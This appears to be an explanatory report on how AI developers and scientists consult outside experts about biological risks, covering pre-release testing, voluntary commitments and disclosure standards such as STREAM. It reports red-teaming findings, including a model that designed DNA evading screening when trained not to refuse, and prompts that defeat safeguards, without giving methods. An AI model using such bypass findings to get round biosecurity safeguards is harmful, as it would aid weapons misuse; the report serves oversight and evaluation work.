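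OpenAI also used material from outside scientists to test GPT-6.2. Turner describes a test called Bio-Probe, which OpenAI ran using 21 experimental results from seven academics. They had not yet shared these results publicly, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The model read about each experiment and estimated the probability that the result would support a given hypothesis. In Sequitur Research's simulated laboratory exercise, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a way to check its initial findings.

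SecureBio's pre-release test of GPT-6.2 Astra, described earlier, had a more direct effect, because OpenAI changed the model in response and SecureBio published its own report. The consultation worked well, but it was an easy case for OpenAI, which could correct the refusals and still launch the model. If SecureBio had concluded that the model was too capable to release safely, its advice would have been much harder for OpenAI to follow.

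The table compares the three consultations with the fullest accounts.

| | AlphaFold 3 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | More than 50 unnamed experts | Expert panels and Frontier Design Group | SecureBio |
| Stage | Throughout AlphaFold's development | Before release | Before release |
| Access to the model | Not stated | Mostly an earlier version without safeguards | Versions with and without filters |
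| Effect on release | Not stated | Outside input "contributes to" launch decisions | OpenAI changed how the model responded |
| What the public can read | The company's conclusion | Scores and findings in the company's words | SecureBio's own report |

The evidence on Google's language models is older and suggests that Google relied less on experts' judgment than its rivals did. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, found that automatically graded benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk evaluations, compared with about 50% at OpenAI and 40% at Anthropic. Automatic grading doesn't require anyone with relevant experience to look at the model's answers.

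The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found that only Anthropic had reported an uplift study with human participants. In that study, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Both comparisons predate the current generation of models, so Google's practice may have changed.

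### Government testing before release

Government institutes can in principle offer access to classified knowledge about weapons programmes, which most private experts cannot. Anthropic lists biological red-teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5, and lists CAISI again in its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

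In the reports that followed, government testing is easier to find for cybersecurity than for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* report lists the UK AI Security Institute under its tests of cyber safeguards, and Anthropic credits the same institute with cyber testing of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's list of biological tests for Mythos 5.1 does not include a government institute. Governments may still be testing models for biological risk without the reports mentioning it, because an institute that found something alarming might share it only with the developer and security officials.

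Official testers also work under practical limits. Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* describes an early government test of an Anthropic model, where the government institute running it warned that it had been short of time and resources. Real users would probably find more ways past the safeguards because they have longer to try.

The news site Forkast reports that a White House framework finalised on 4 August 2026 excludes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from federal security review. The exclusion covers Evo 2 and the many other biological AI models that academics release openly, even though their developers cannot recall them later.

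### When the developer picks, pays and summarises its advisers

The main weakness of these consultations is that the developer usually controls the whole process. It can pick experts who tend to see little danger, and experts who hope for more work may soften their criticism. The developer can then describe the advice in whatever way suits the launch. Readers would struggle to notice any of this without knowing who the experts were or what they wrote.

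Of these, control over the summary probably matters most. METR took no fee from Anthropic, but it needed the company's permission to test an unreleased model, and Anthropic could edit its text. METR was protected because it wrote the first draft and had to approve the final one. The experts who advised on AlphaFold 3 had no comparable public protection. Even if they were all independent and unpaid, readers would know only what Google DeepMind concluded after talking to them.

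Developers have partial answers to this. Google DeepMind can point to its council's review and to its comparison with existing tools. The council's review adds little independence, since the council belongs to the company. The comparison could help more, because other scientists could repeat it if they had the details. Anthropic says that outside evaluators' input contributes to its risk judgments and launch decisions, which gives them a role but not a veto. Its scoring scale is a better safeguard, because a number is harder to play down than a vague summary of someone's opinion.

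Anthropic also publishes some findings that are inconvenient for it. The crop exercise suggested that the model could make up for much of the generalists' missing expertise, and Anthropic admitted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The chemist's dissenting score of 0 is poor evidence of this openness, because it implied that the model was too useless to be dangerous and so favoured release. Readers still don't have a statement from the biology experts, in their own words, on whether they agreed with the decision.

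Security is a stronger reason for keeping the circle of experts small. Testers often need a model without safeguards, which is also what an attacker would want. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough to get access to such a model. Anthropic searched the chats with another AI model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with a sample of the red-teaming chats, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

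This incident is a good reason to vet testers carefully, but not to let the developer write up the testers' findings. Anthropic could give a few vetted specialists full access and let them publish their own conclusions, with dangerous details removed. METR's work on AI research already comes close to this.

Developers may struggle to find enough suitable specialists. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025. SecureBio has helped build tests that Anthropic uses, tested a model for OpenAI and written about one of Anthropic's risk reports. Its experience makes it a natural choice, but if its experts misjudge a threat, several companies' assessments could contain the same mistake.

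Outsiders can also test models after release, when they depend much less on the developer's cooperation. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular testing with 542 expert-written prompts, ranging from harmless biology to the most dangerous topics. Between 6 October and 5 November 2026, SecureBio ran the prompts on models from ten developers. Most models behaved consistently, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering 57%. A model report published at launch could not have recorded this change. But these tests measure how a finished product responds, and they come too late to affect the decision to release it. Outside experts still need the developer to give them access if they are to learn what the model could do without its safeguards.

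## How have scientists agreed on shared commitments, and who took part?

Scientists have mostly agreed on shared commitments by holding invitation-only meetings and then publishing a text for others to sign. No single AI developer runs these consultations, so no company can pick all the advisers or control the summary of what they said. But all of the resulting commitments have been voluntary so far.

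### The protein-design commitments

The most detailed promises cover the use of AI to design proteins. They began at a summit organised by the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design in Seattle on 25 October 2023. According to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*, participants included protein designers, funders, White House science officials, and specialists in cybersecurity, DNA synthesis and emergency response. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, told GeekWire (2024) that the "explicit model" was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA.

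Haydon and nine others wrote the resulting statement, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. Carter, Curtis and colleagues (2024) released it that March. Only researchers who develop AI for predicting or designing biomolecules can sign it, although anyone can join a separate list of supporters. Only two of the ten drafters are signatories, and most of the others work in policy, ethics, funding or communications.

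Signatories make ten promises, including to avoid research that is likely to cause overall harm, to help respond to outbreaks, and to look for meaningful risks in their software and reduce them. They also agree to report concerning research practices, which could mean a colleague who intends to design something harmful or a laboratory that breaks the law. And they agree to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. The drafters' reason is that a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and making it usually starts with a DNA order.

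The commitments favour open publication. Carter and colleagues believe that the benefits of openly sharing scientific methods strongly outweigh the risks, and that nobody should exaggerate a danger to justify limiting open science. Under the commitments, developers should restrict a model only if they find a meaningful risk that they cannot resolve, and should avoid creating "roadmaps for misuse" when red-teaming. The drafters do not define "meaningful risk", so each developer has to decide whether its own model poses one.

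Signatories face no formal penalty for breaking a promise. GeekWire reports that the organisers did not intend to enforce the commitments, and a signature does not bind the scientist's employer. Signatories should report concerns to "appropriate authorities", but the drafters do not name any. The promise about DNA is easy to check because laboratories have records of their orders, and Carter and colleagues suggest that journals could require authors to use screened DNA. Proving that someone had failed to look for meaningful risks would be much harder. The Asilomar guidelines gained force when NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, but the protein-design commitments had no such backing when they came out.

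More than 170 heads of research teams signed the commitments in 2024, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, and the list had grown to 186 by April 2025. They worked in 23 countries, but more than half were in the United States. Six worked at institutions in China and none in India or Africa, though several African public-health specialists are on the supporters' list. No Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signatories, but two had signed by April 2025.

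A follow-up workshop in January 2025 produced recommendations for scientists, policy specialists and funders. Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025) published these recommendations in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*. Five of the twelve authors had also drafted the original commitments.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's forum

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, set out to involve more countries. It held the first meeting of its International AI-Bio Forum, now called the AIxBio Global Forum, online on 10 and 11 April 2024. More than 25 people took part, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, representatives of multilateral institutions, and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the UK and the US. Participants wanted to include countries without advanced AI. One said that countries will have to invest to benefit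 from AI but will face its risks even if they don't.

The forum now has more than 25 members, and NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page names the 19 who wanted their participation known. They include virologists and biosecurity researchers from Africa and Asia, an Indian lieutenant general, and an executive from the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the company's account of its AlphaFold 3 consultation, is also a member. The forum therefore includes developers as well as people who don't depend on them for access to a model.

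Smaller working groups prepare material for the full forum to discuss. The first two brought together more than 50 experts between them in autumn 2024, according to Teran, a consultant who wrote NTI's account of the meetings. The group on guardrails for biological design tools met on 25 September. Its members discussed managed access, for which NTI has a separate framework, and two safeguards for the tools themselves:

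- Design tools could record how someone had used them, which would help a DNA supplier judge what the customer intended to make.
- The tools could check what users enter and the designs that come out. Looking for similarity to known toxins and pathogens would not be enough, because a new design may work like a known toxin without having a similar sequence, so the group wanted further work on judging harm from a protein's structure or predicted function.

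The group on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations met on 17 October. It wanted better tracking of technical advances, standard ways to evaluate models, more testing by third parties, and a clear public account of the main risks. Both groups' conclusions are mostly priorities for further work. Teran's account does not include a score at which a developer should withhold a model, or a deadline for action.

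In 2025 the forum issued a public statement, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark, an Anthropic employee, and scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agree that AI could make biological attacks easier, more harmful and harder to defend against. They think that within a few years someone might be able to use AI to design a pathogen worse than any in nature, unless developers build sufficient guardrails.

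The signatories call for governance and technical safeguards without specifying which. NTI presents specific proposals as its own in a separate announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, including using regulation and financial incentives to spread good practice. Leaving these proposals out of the signed statement probably made it easier for people from rival countries and companies to sign, but it also means that signing doesn't show support for regulation.

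NTI took the statement to Geneva for an event alongside a 2025 meeting on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The event brought the statement to diplomats' attention but did not oblige their governments to act.

In 2026, NTI launched the newest working group, on the tests themselves, with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The group includes experts from China, the European Union, the UK and the US, and aims to make test results comparable between organisations and countries (NTI, 2026). A separate expert consultation helped shape STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests.

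### The Paris workshop

RAND and NTI held a joint workshop on 11 February 2025, as an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Government was more involved than in the earlier meetings, because staff from several countries' AI safety institutes took part alongside AI developers and biosecurity experts. The workshop was also less international. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes the participants as coming from "advanced industrial economies".

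A year earlier, the InterAcademy Partnership (2024) had invited a broader group, 38 participants from 32 countries, to Trieste to discuss AI and biosecurity. The meeting was a rehearsal for a scientific advisory body to the Biological Weapons Convention.

The participants in Paris recommended "if–then" thresholds, under which a warning sign triggers a precaution even if nobody can calculate the overall risk. They also wanted safe stand-ins for dangerous experiments, and ways for AI developers and biosecurity experts to share information without exposing private data. NTI reports that they stressed the importance of technical experts agreeing on red lines, meaning capabilities that would pose an unacceptable biological risk, but this is not itself an agreement on any red line.

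### The US request for comments

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the public 60 days to comment on AI models for chemistry and biology. It asked how to test models, prevent misuse, and involve experts in assessing risk. NIST promised in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) to post all relevant comments "without change or redaction". This made the consultation much more transparent than an invited workshop, but experts could not safely describe unpublished vulnerabilities in their comments.

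Three of the answers came from groups with different interests. One came from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies how to prevent pandemics and biological attacks. Another came from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a public-private partnership of researchers who engineer living systems. The third came from scientists in Rosetta Commons, a group of more than 100 laboratories that develop or use protein-design software. All three groups thought methods for testing biological AI models were immature and wanted to concentrate on the most dangerous capabilities, but they disagreed about how to find the models that have those capabilities.

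In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024), the Johns Hopkins centre proposed scrutinising a model if its developer claimed that it had a capability of concern, if its training data included highly sensitive biological information, or if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations. The computing threshold came from a 2023 executive order, and the centre wanted officials to revise it regularly.

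In the Rosetta scientists' *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) called computing power an "especially flawed" measure of risk. Their best example is GEMME, one of the most effective models for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. It trains in minutes on an ordinary laptop, so a computing threshold would miss it. The Johns Hopkins centre's other two criteria might still catch such a model, so the example is a good argument against relying on computing power alone.

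The centre also wanted a standard set of tests. The government or another third party could provide these so that each laboratory didn't have to invent its own. The centre suggested starting with existing measures of scientific performance. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had already compared versions trained with and without potentially dangerous viral sequences. Leaving the sequences out made the model worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but did not unduly harm its performance on other proteins. Curtis and colleagues doubted that a single framework could cover models with such different inputs and outputs. The centre acknowledged that its first tests would not suit every model.

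Groups also differed over training data. The Johns Hopkins centre wanted rules against releasing the most sensitive biological data, with access for legitimate researchers. EBRC judged in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that controlling access to publicly developed datasets was probably not feasible, because scientists around the world would have to change how they work and others might recreate the data. The two positions are compatible if someone can define a small, clear set of data to restrict.

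EBRC gave the most attention to the hazards of publishing test results. It wanted access controls on detailed methods, test questions and results, because these could show people how to get around a model's safeguards. It also recommended delaying wide publication of red-teaming results until the developers of every model likely to share a flaw had time to fix it. For flaws that are hard to fix, it said only that organisers should consider how to disclose them.

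Curtis and colleagues were more worried about the effects of restricting models. Scientists can't fully check or build on a model if they can't see its code and weights. A small academic group might also be unable to vet users, so requiring vetting could make its model unavailable to everyone. Curtis and colleagues asked for outside support if access controls were necessary, and wanted stronger DNA screening to be a priority.

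NIST had said only that the answers "may inform" its approach, and there is little sign that they did. NIST's page *U.S. AI Safety Institute Issues Request for Information* (2024), last updated in February 2025, has no summary of the comments or reply to them, and still describes the comment period as open. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that set the computing threshold. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials may have used the comments internally, but the federal research policy of July 2026 left most purely computational work alone.

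### Who disagreed

The Rosetta scientists ran a survey, so theirs has the best record of disagreement of these consultations. About 54 people responded, most of them in Europe, and roughly three-quarters did so at a conference in Denmark. Respondents differed widely on whether safety or security could sometimes justify limiting access to protein-design tools. Most did not think the justifications developers had given were credible.

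Some of the scientists suspected companies of citing biosecurity concerns to protect commercial interests. Google DeepMind had withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations, citing potentially unsafe uses. It also withheld the weights of AlphaFold 3, then announced after an open letter from scientists that it would release them within six months. Curtis and colleagues thought this reversal raised questions about the original reason for withholding the weights. The reversal doesn't prove that the original reason was insincere, but it helps explain why researchers want to see the evidence behind a restriction.

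The survey is too small and self-selected to represent the whole field. Most respondents felt confident they could judge the risks of their own research, but when asked for examples, none described testing an AI model for risk. Curtis and colleagues note that many respondents may use AI models rather than build them.

The other consultations reveal less about disagreement. A list of signatories shows who agreed to a text, but not how many people read it and declined. The published accounts of the NTI and Paris meetings concentrate on what participants supported. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 50 experts in Washington, does describe disagreement. Some participants expected AI to speed up dangerous work, while others cautioned that laboratory biology would remain difficult, but the report does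 not give the number on each side.

Headcounts also overstate the number of independent opinions, because some people took part in several of these efforts. Andrew Hebbeler and Claire Qureshi helped draft the protein-design commitments, belong to the NTI forum, signed its 2025 statement and co-wrote the recommendations from the follow-up workshop. Samuel Curtis helped draft both the commitments and the Rosetta scientists' answer. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but Curtis and colleagues warn that non-profits working between science and policy may not adequately represent active researchers, who often lack the time or incentive to take part.

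### Why many of the meetings were closed

Security is one reason. Carter and colleagues wanted scientists, regulators and others to review risk assessment results at "regular, secure meetings", where they could discuss details that might help an attacker. Participants in the Washington roundtable suggested sharing sensitive details through protected channels and publishing general findings for democratic accountability.

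NTI gives a more practical explanation for its forum's structure. It wants recommendations that have had international consideration but remain "focused and actionable", which is easier with 25 people than with an open conference. Several participants in Washington also saw a diplomatic benefit, because they thought informal contact between experts could still make progress when official negotiations were slow.

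These are good reasons to limit who attends and to keep technical details private, but weaker reasons to leave disagreements out of the published account, since revealing that a third of participants opposed a recommendation is rarely dangerous. Some experts, especially those who work for governments, may speak freely only if nobody can identify them. Organisers could protect them by taking an anonymous vote and publishing the totals, much as the Rosetta scientists did with their survey.

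## What should a report on a biological evaluation disclose?

Two voluntary guidelines directly address what to disclose, and neither replaces developers' legal reporting duties. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of March 2025 sorts information by how widely it is safe to share. STREAM, a standard from August 2025, lists what a developer must state for outsiders to judge a test. The two are compatible on most points but differ on how much to say about threat models, test methods and elicitation.

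### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum based its tiers on discussions with experts and describes them as preliminary thinking among its member companies. The tiers apply to benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. By default, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

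Tier 1 is for the public. It contains:

- the research question and the general scientific field;
- the type of test, with full methods and results if the benchmark is already public;
- the biological expertise and AI experience of any human participants;
- the models tested, some example tasks and the method of analysis;
- the main findings, including an overall risk level with and without safeguards;
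- the limitations of the study.

A report on a benchmark should include one sample question, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed.

Tier 2 is for trusted networks, which can include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key vendors. They would receive fully specified threat models, in-depth methods, detailed interpretation of the results, and the techniques testers used to improve the model's performance. The Forum would keep threat models for the most serious threats mostly private even within these networks. It would also limit the detailed methods of uplift studies to this tier or keep them private.

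Tier 3 is private. It covers specific vulnerabilities in a model, the training data used to make a model better at a biology benchmark, and private test datasets. Only those who need it to make a decision should have it, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency.

A vulnerability can move out of Tier 3 once the developer has fixed it, or after a period agreed in advance, for example 12 months. Before then, a tester can tell a trusted network that an exploitable model exists, as long as they don't identify the model or the method. The Forum does not explain what to do if the vulnerability can still be exploited when the period ends. This gap matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

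Eight of the 18 items can move between tiers depending on the result. In Tier 1 these are the models tested, the task examples, the method of analysis and the main findings. In Tier 2 they are the threat models, the detailed interpretation and the performance techniques, and in Tier 3 only the specific vulnerabilities. For instance, even a one-line summary of a finding that confirms a new biological threat may be too sensitive to publish.

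The Forum's advice is inconsistent about whether to name a publicly released model, so a developer could cite it in support of either choice. In one passage, the Forum recommends naming the model so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. In another, it recommends withholding the name of any model with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk.

### The STREAM standard

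*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out the information readers need to check a developer's claims. Its eight authors include staff of METR, SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI. They revised their drafts after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. This first version covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, although it adds some preliminary advice on uplift studies.

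STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

1. Threat relevance. The developer names the capability that each benchmark measures and the threat model behind it. It states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. It also gives a sample question and answer.
2. Test construction, grading and scoring. This covers the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answers and who checked them. If people did the grading, the developer describes them and how often they agreed. If an AI model did it, the developer names the model, describes its instructions and says whether anyone compared its marks with a human's. Automated graders can favour answers from their own model family.
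3. Model elicitation. The developer identifies the version tested, the safeguards that were on, any attempts to get around them, and the prompts, tools and computing limits.
4. Model performance. The developer gives the average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs and any results under other conditions. The best score can matter more than the average, because one dangerous answer may be enough.
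5. Baseline performance. The developer reports how well people did on the same test, who they were, and what time and resources they had. If there is no human comparison, it explains why and offers another one. Comparing a model only with other models can hide how capable they have all become.
6. Interpretation of results. The developer states its conclusion about risk, what evidence would have changed that conclusion, and how much it expects performance to improve over the next three to six months. It also says how long staff had to consider the results before launch and whether they disagreed.

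McCaslin and colleagues also turned the criteria into a scoring rubric. For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement, one point for meeting a fuller one and nothing otherwise. Graders score each benchmark separately, except on interpretation, which they score once for the whole model report. The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

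McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. Even a perfect score would not show that a model is safe, because a developer could run a poor test, draw a bad conclusion from it and get full marks for describing both clearly.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has written a private benchmark of 200 questions about why virology experiments fail. Its new model, tested with web search and without safeguards, answers 62% of them correctly. Twelve virologists average 41%. The developer's red-teamers also find a prompt that makes the finished product answer questions it should refuse.

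| Item | Forum tiers | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Publish, but possibly without naming virology | Publish |
| Threat model | Share the full version with trusted networks | Publish the type of attacker, the kind of agent and the AI capability |
| Design and grading | Publish an outline and share the details with trusted networks | Publish, including who wrote and checked the answers |
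| One sample question | Publish with the virus removed, if that makes it safe | Publish with sensitive parts removed, plus a sample answer |
| The other 199 questions | Keep private | No need to publish |
| Model tested | Publish, unless naming it would expose a dangerous weakness | Publish the exact version and the active safeguards |
| Elicitation | Share with trusted networks; publish only general techniques or hours spent | Publish prompts, tools and limits; use attestation for hazardous details |
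| Scores of 62% and 41% | Publish, unless the finding is too sensitive | Publish with margins of error and the number of runs |
| The twelve virologists | Publish their expertise | Also publish how they were recruited, their time and their resources |
| Interpretation | Publish the overall risk level and share the full analysis with trusted networks | Publish the reasoning, what would have changed it, and any disagreement |
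| The prompt that defeats the safeguards | Keep private until fixed, or for a set period | Omit and show to an independent party |

Several of these answers depend on how the 62% score is interpreted. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for a similar test, a score below the novice average of 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and more testing is needed. By that reasoning, the developer can't cite the invented model's score as strong evidence that it lacks the ability, but the score doesn't prove that a novice could use the model to make a virus. The Forum does not say whether outscoring experts on one benchmark counts as crossing a danger threshold, so the developer would have to decide.

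SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and published details that help a reader judge the result without explaining how to do anything dangerous. Its Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, mostly about troubleshooting laboratory work. A pre-release version of the model scored 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points, over at least ten runs, and did better than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio also reported that the model refused none of the questions, that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters, and that testers had access for about a week. It noted that experts often answer only some of the questions, which makes the human comparison less exact.

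### Threat models, methods and elicitation

The two guidelines differ less on threat models than they appear to in the table. McCaslin and colleagues' example describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, for whom specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier. Anthropic already publishes capability thresholds at roughly this level of detail. The Forum does not define a "fully specified" threat model, but it presumably means something closer to a plan that names a particular pathogen and gives the steps in order. A developer could comply with both guidelines by publishing the short description and sharing the plan with a trusted network.

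The Forum and STREAM do conflict over methods. The Forum would keep the detailed design of many private benchmarks within trusted networks, because it may be hazardous or proprietary. Under STREAM, the public would learn how the developer wrote the questions, trained the graders and settled disagreements between them. STREAM's position is stronger, because knowing how often three graders agreed helps readers decide whether to trust the 62% without helping anyone grow a virus. The Forum also combines safety and commercial reasons for secrecy, so when a developer withholds a method, readers can't tell whether it is protecting the public or its own business.

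Experts disagree most openly about elicitation. The Forum acknowledges in a footnote that many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but there was not enough consensus to put these in Tier 1. The worry is that malicious users would copy them. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise how much elicitation affects the score, citing research in which better prompting, tools or supporting software let a model rival significantly larger ones. Readers learn very little about how hard testers tried from a bare statement that they used "custom fine-tuning", meaning further training for the test.

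Whether a developer should disclose its prompts should probably depend on the result. If the hypothetical model had scored 20%, readers would need to know whether the testers had used it properly, because a weak effort could produce the same score. A score of 62% clearly shows the ability, so readers lose less if the developer withholds its prompts. They would still want to know how easily someone else could get the same answers, because a model that beats virologists when asked a plain question is more worrying than one that needs six weeks of specialist work first. Publishing the hours spent, as the Forum suggests, would give readers much of this information without revealing the prompts.

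### Attestation

If details are too hazardous to publish, STREAM lets a developer leave them out of the model report without losing marks. The developer must show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and say which information it shared. That party must then provide an attestation, a statement for the report that it has seen and checked the missing details. In the invented example, an institute could read all 200 questions and the prompts, then confirm that the test was fair and that the testers had followed good practice.

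Under the Forum's tiers, people in a trusted network may learn a great deal about a test, but the Forum does not ask them to tell the public anything. Adding attestation could make the tiers more useful without making them less secure, since the same institute could receive the same documents and also publish a short statement.

The value of an outside party's statement depends on what it covers. An institute that has only seen the prompts can say much less than one that has judged whether they brought out the model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues give little guidance on who counts as independent or on what happens if the outside party disagrees with the developer. A company could choose a sympathetic reviewer and ask for a narrow statement. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 wanted a more demanding review, with access to all the unpublished data.

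SecureBio has stricter rules for its own assessments. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio itself decides what hazardous material to withhold, guided by BioTIER, its list of prompts that models should refuse, and by advice from academics, civil society and governments. It then states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions. That statement is probably the most useful one an attestation could contain. SecureBio discloses that some companies pay its costs, and it refuses any funding that depends on the results. It also has an interest in the wider use of attestation, because two of STREAM's authors work there and it is an obvious candidate to do the checking.

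AI companies accept outside checks, at least in principle. In a later report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how third-party assessments can help confirm a developer's safety claims "in appropriate contexts". Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems still get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, food supply chains or company accounts. Company accounts are a close parallel because investors rely on an auditor to check records they will never see.

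Outsiders can't always make up for an incomplete report by testing the model after launch. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. These safeguards may stop attackers, but they also make the public more dependent on what the developer chose to report.

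### Publishing less about more dangerous models

The Forum's brief accepts less disclosure about a model that has crossed a danger threshold than about one that supposedly lacks a capability. The main reason is safety, but credibility also matters. A developer that calls its model harmless can launch it sooner and with cheaper safeguards, so readers have good reason to demand proof. Admitting that a model is dangerous usually works against the developer's interests, so the admission is easier to believe without evidence. The credibility argument is weaker when a reputation for dangerous power helps the developer market its models.

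The objection to this exception is that the public learns least when the risk is greatest. People can't learn from a risk level alone whether the model helps novices or only experts, how far past the threshold it is, or whether the safeguards are adequate. Officials in a trusted network might find out, but an outside scientist who could have spotted a mistake would not. The developer usually also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold and which details are hazardous, so it could use the exception to hide a badly run test.

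The exception is hard to apply to the most capable models. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above its threshold for known weapons but below the one for new weapons. The Forum does not say whether a developer in this position should publish less because of the first finding or more because of the second. Proving the second finding is also hazardous, because showing that a model fell just short of designing a new weapon means describing how far it got.

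SecureBio's work suggests that evaluators can report a dangerous result fairly fully in public. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks in 2026. When trained not to refuse requests, the model reliably designed DNA sequences that got past a commercial screening system. The version intended for launch refused the task. SecureBio published the screening result and explained that the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice, but its public summary does not describe the method.

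The same summary reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk prompts. The best models refuse more than 90%. The figure is useful to anyone judging OpenAI's safeguards, but an attacker could also use it to find a model that might be easier to misuse. The Forum might have withheld it, because it warns against drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable models. The hazard was smaller because OpenAI had released the model only to a limited group of trusted organisations when SecureBio ran this test.

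The Forum's exception therefore seems reasonable for prompts, laboratory details and working methods of bypassing safeguards. It is much harder to justify for margins of error, the qualifications of the human participants or the fact that staff disagreed about the conclusion, because those details are no more useful to an attacker when the model is dangerous.

### How well model reports meet the standard

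*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of the time. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

Of the 23 criteria in Reed and colleagues' tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. These seven included sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

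Scores for individual benchmarks were lower than these combined figures. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of longer questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The companies also omitted different details. All three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores.

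Some of these omissions could have misled readers. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

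OpenAI's virology result is a clearer example. OpenAI used questions with one correct answer each, and both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models in its recommended format, which requires choosing every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers who saw only the identical scores would have missed a real improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI wrote its report.

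Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons, much like the invented one. Readers could not tell whether the questions required facts or plans, or how precise the answers had to be. Reed and colleagues think a single sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have made this much clearer. It would also reveal too little for future models to learn the test.

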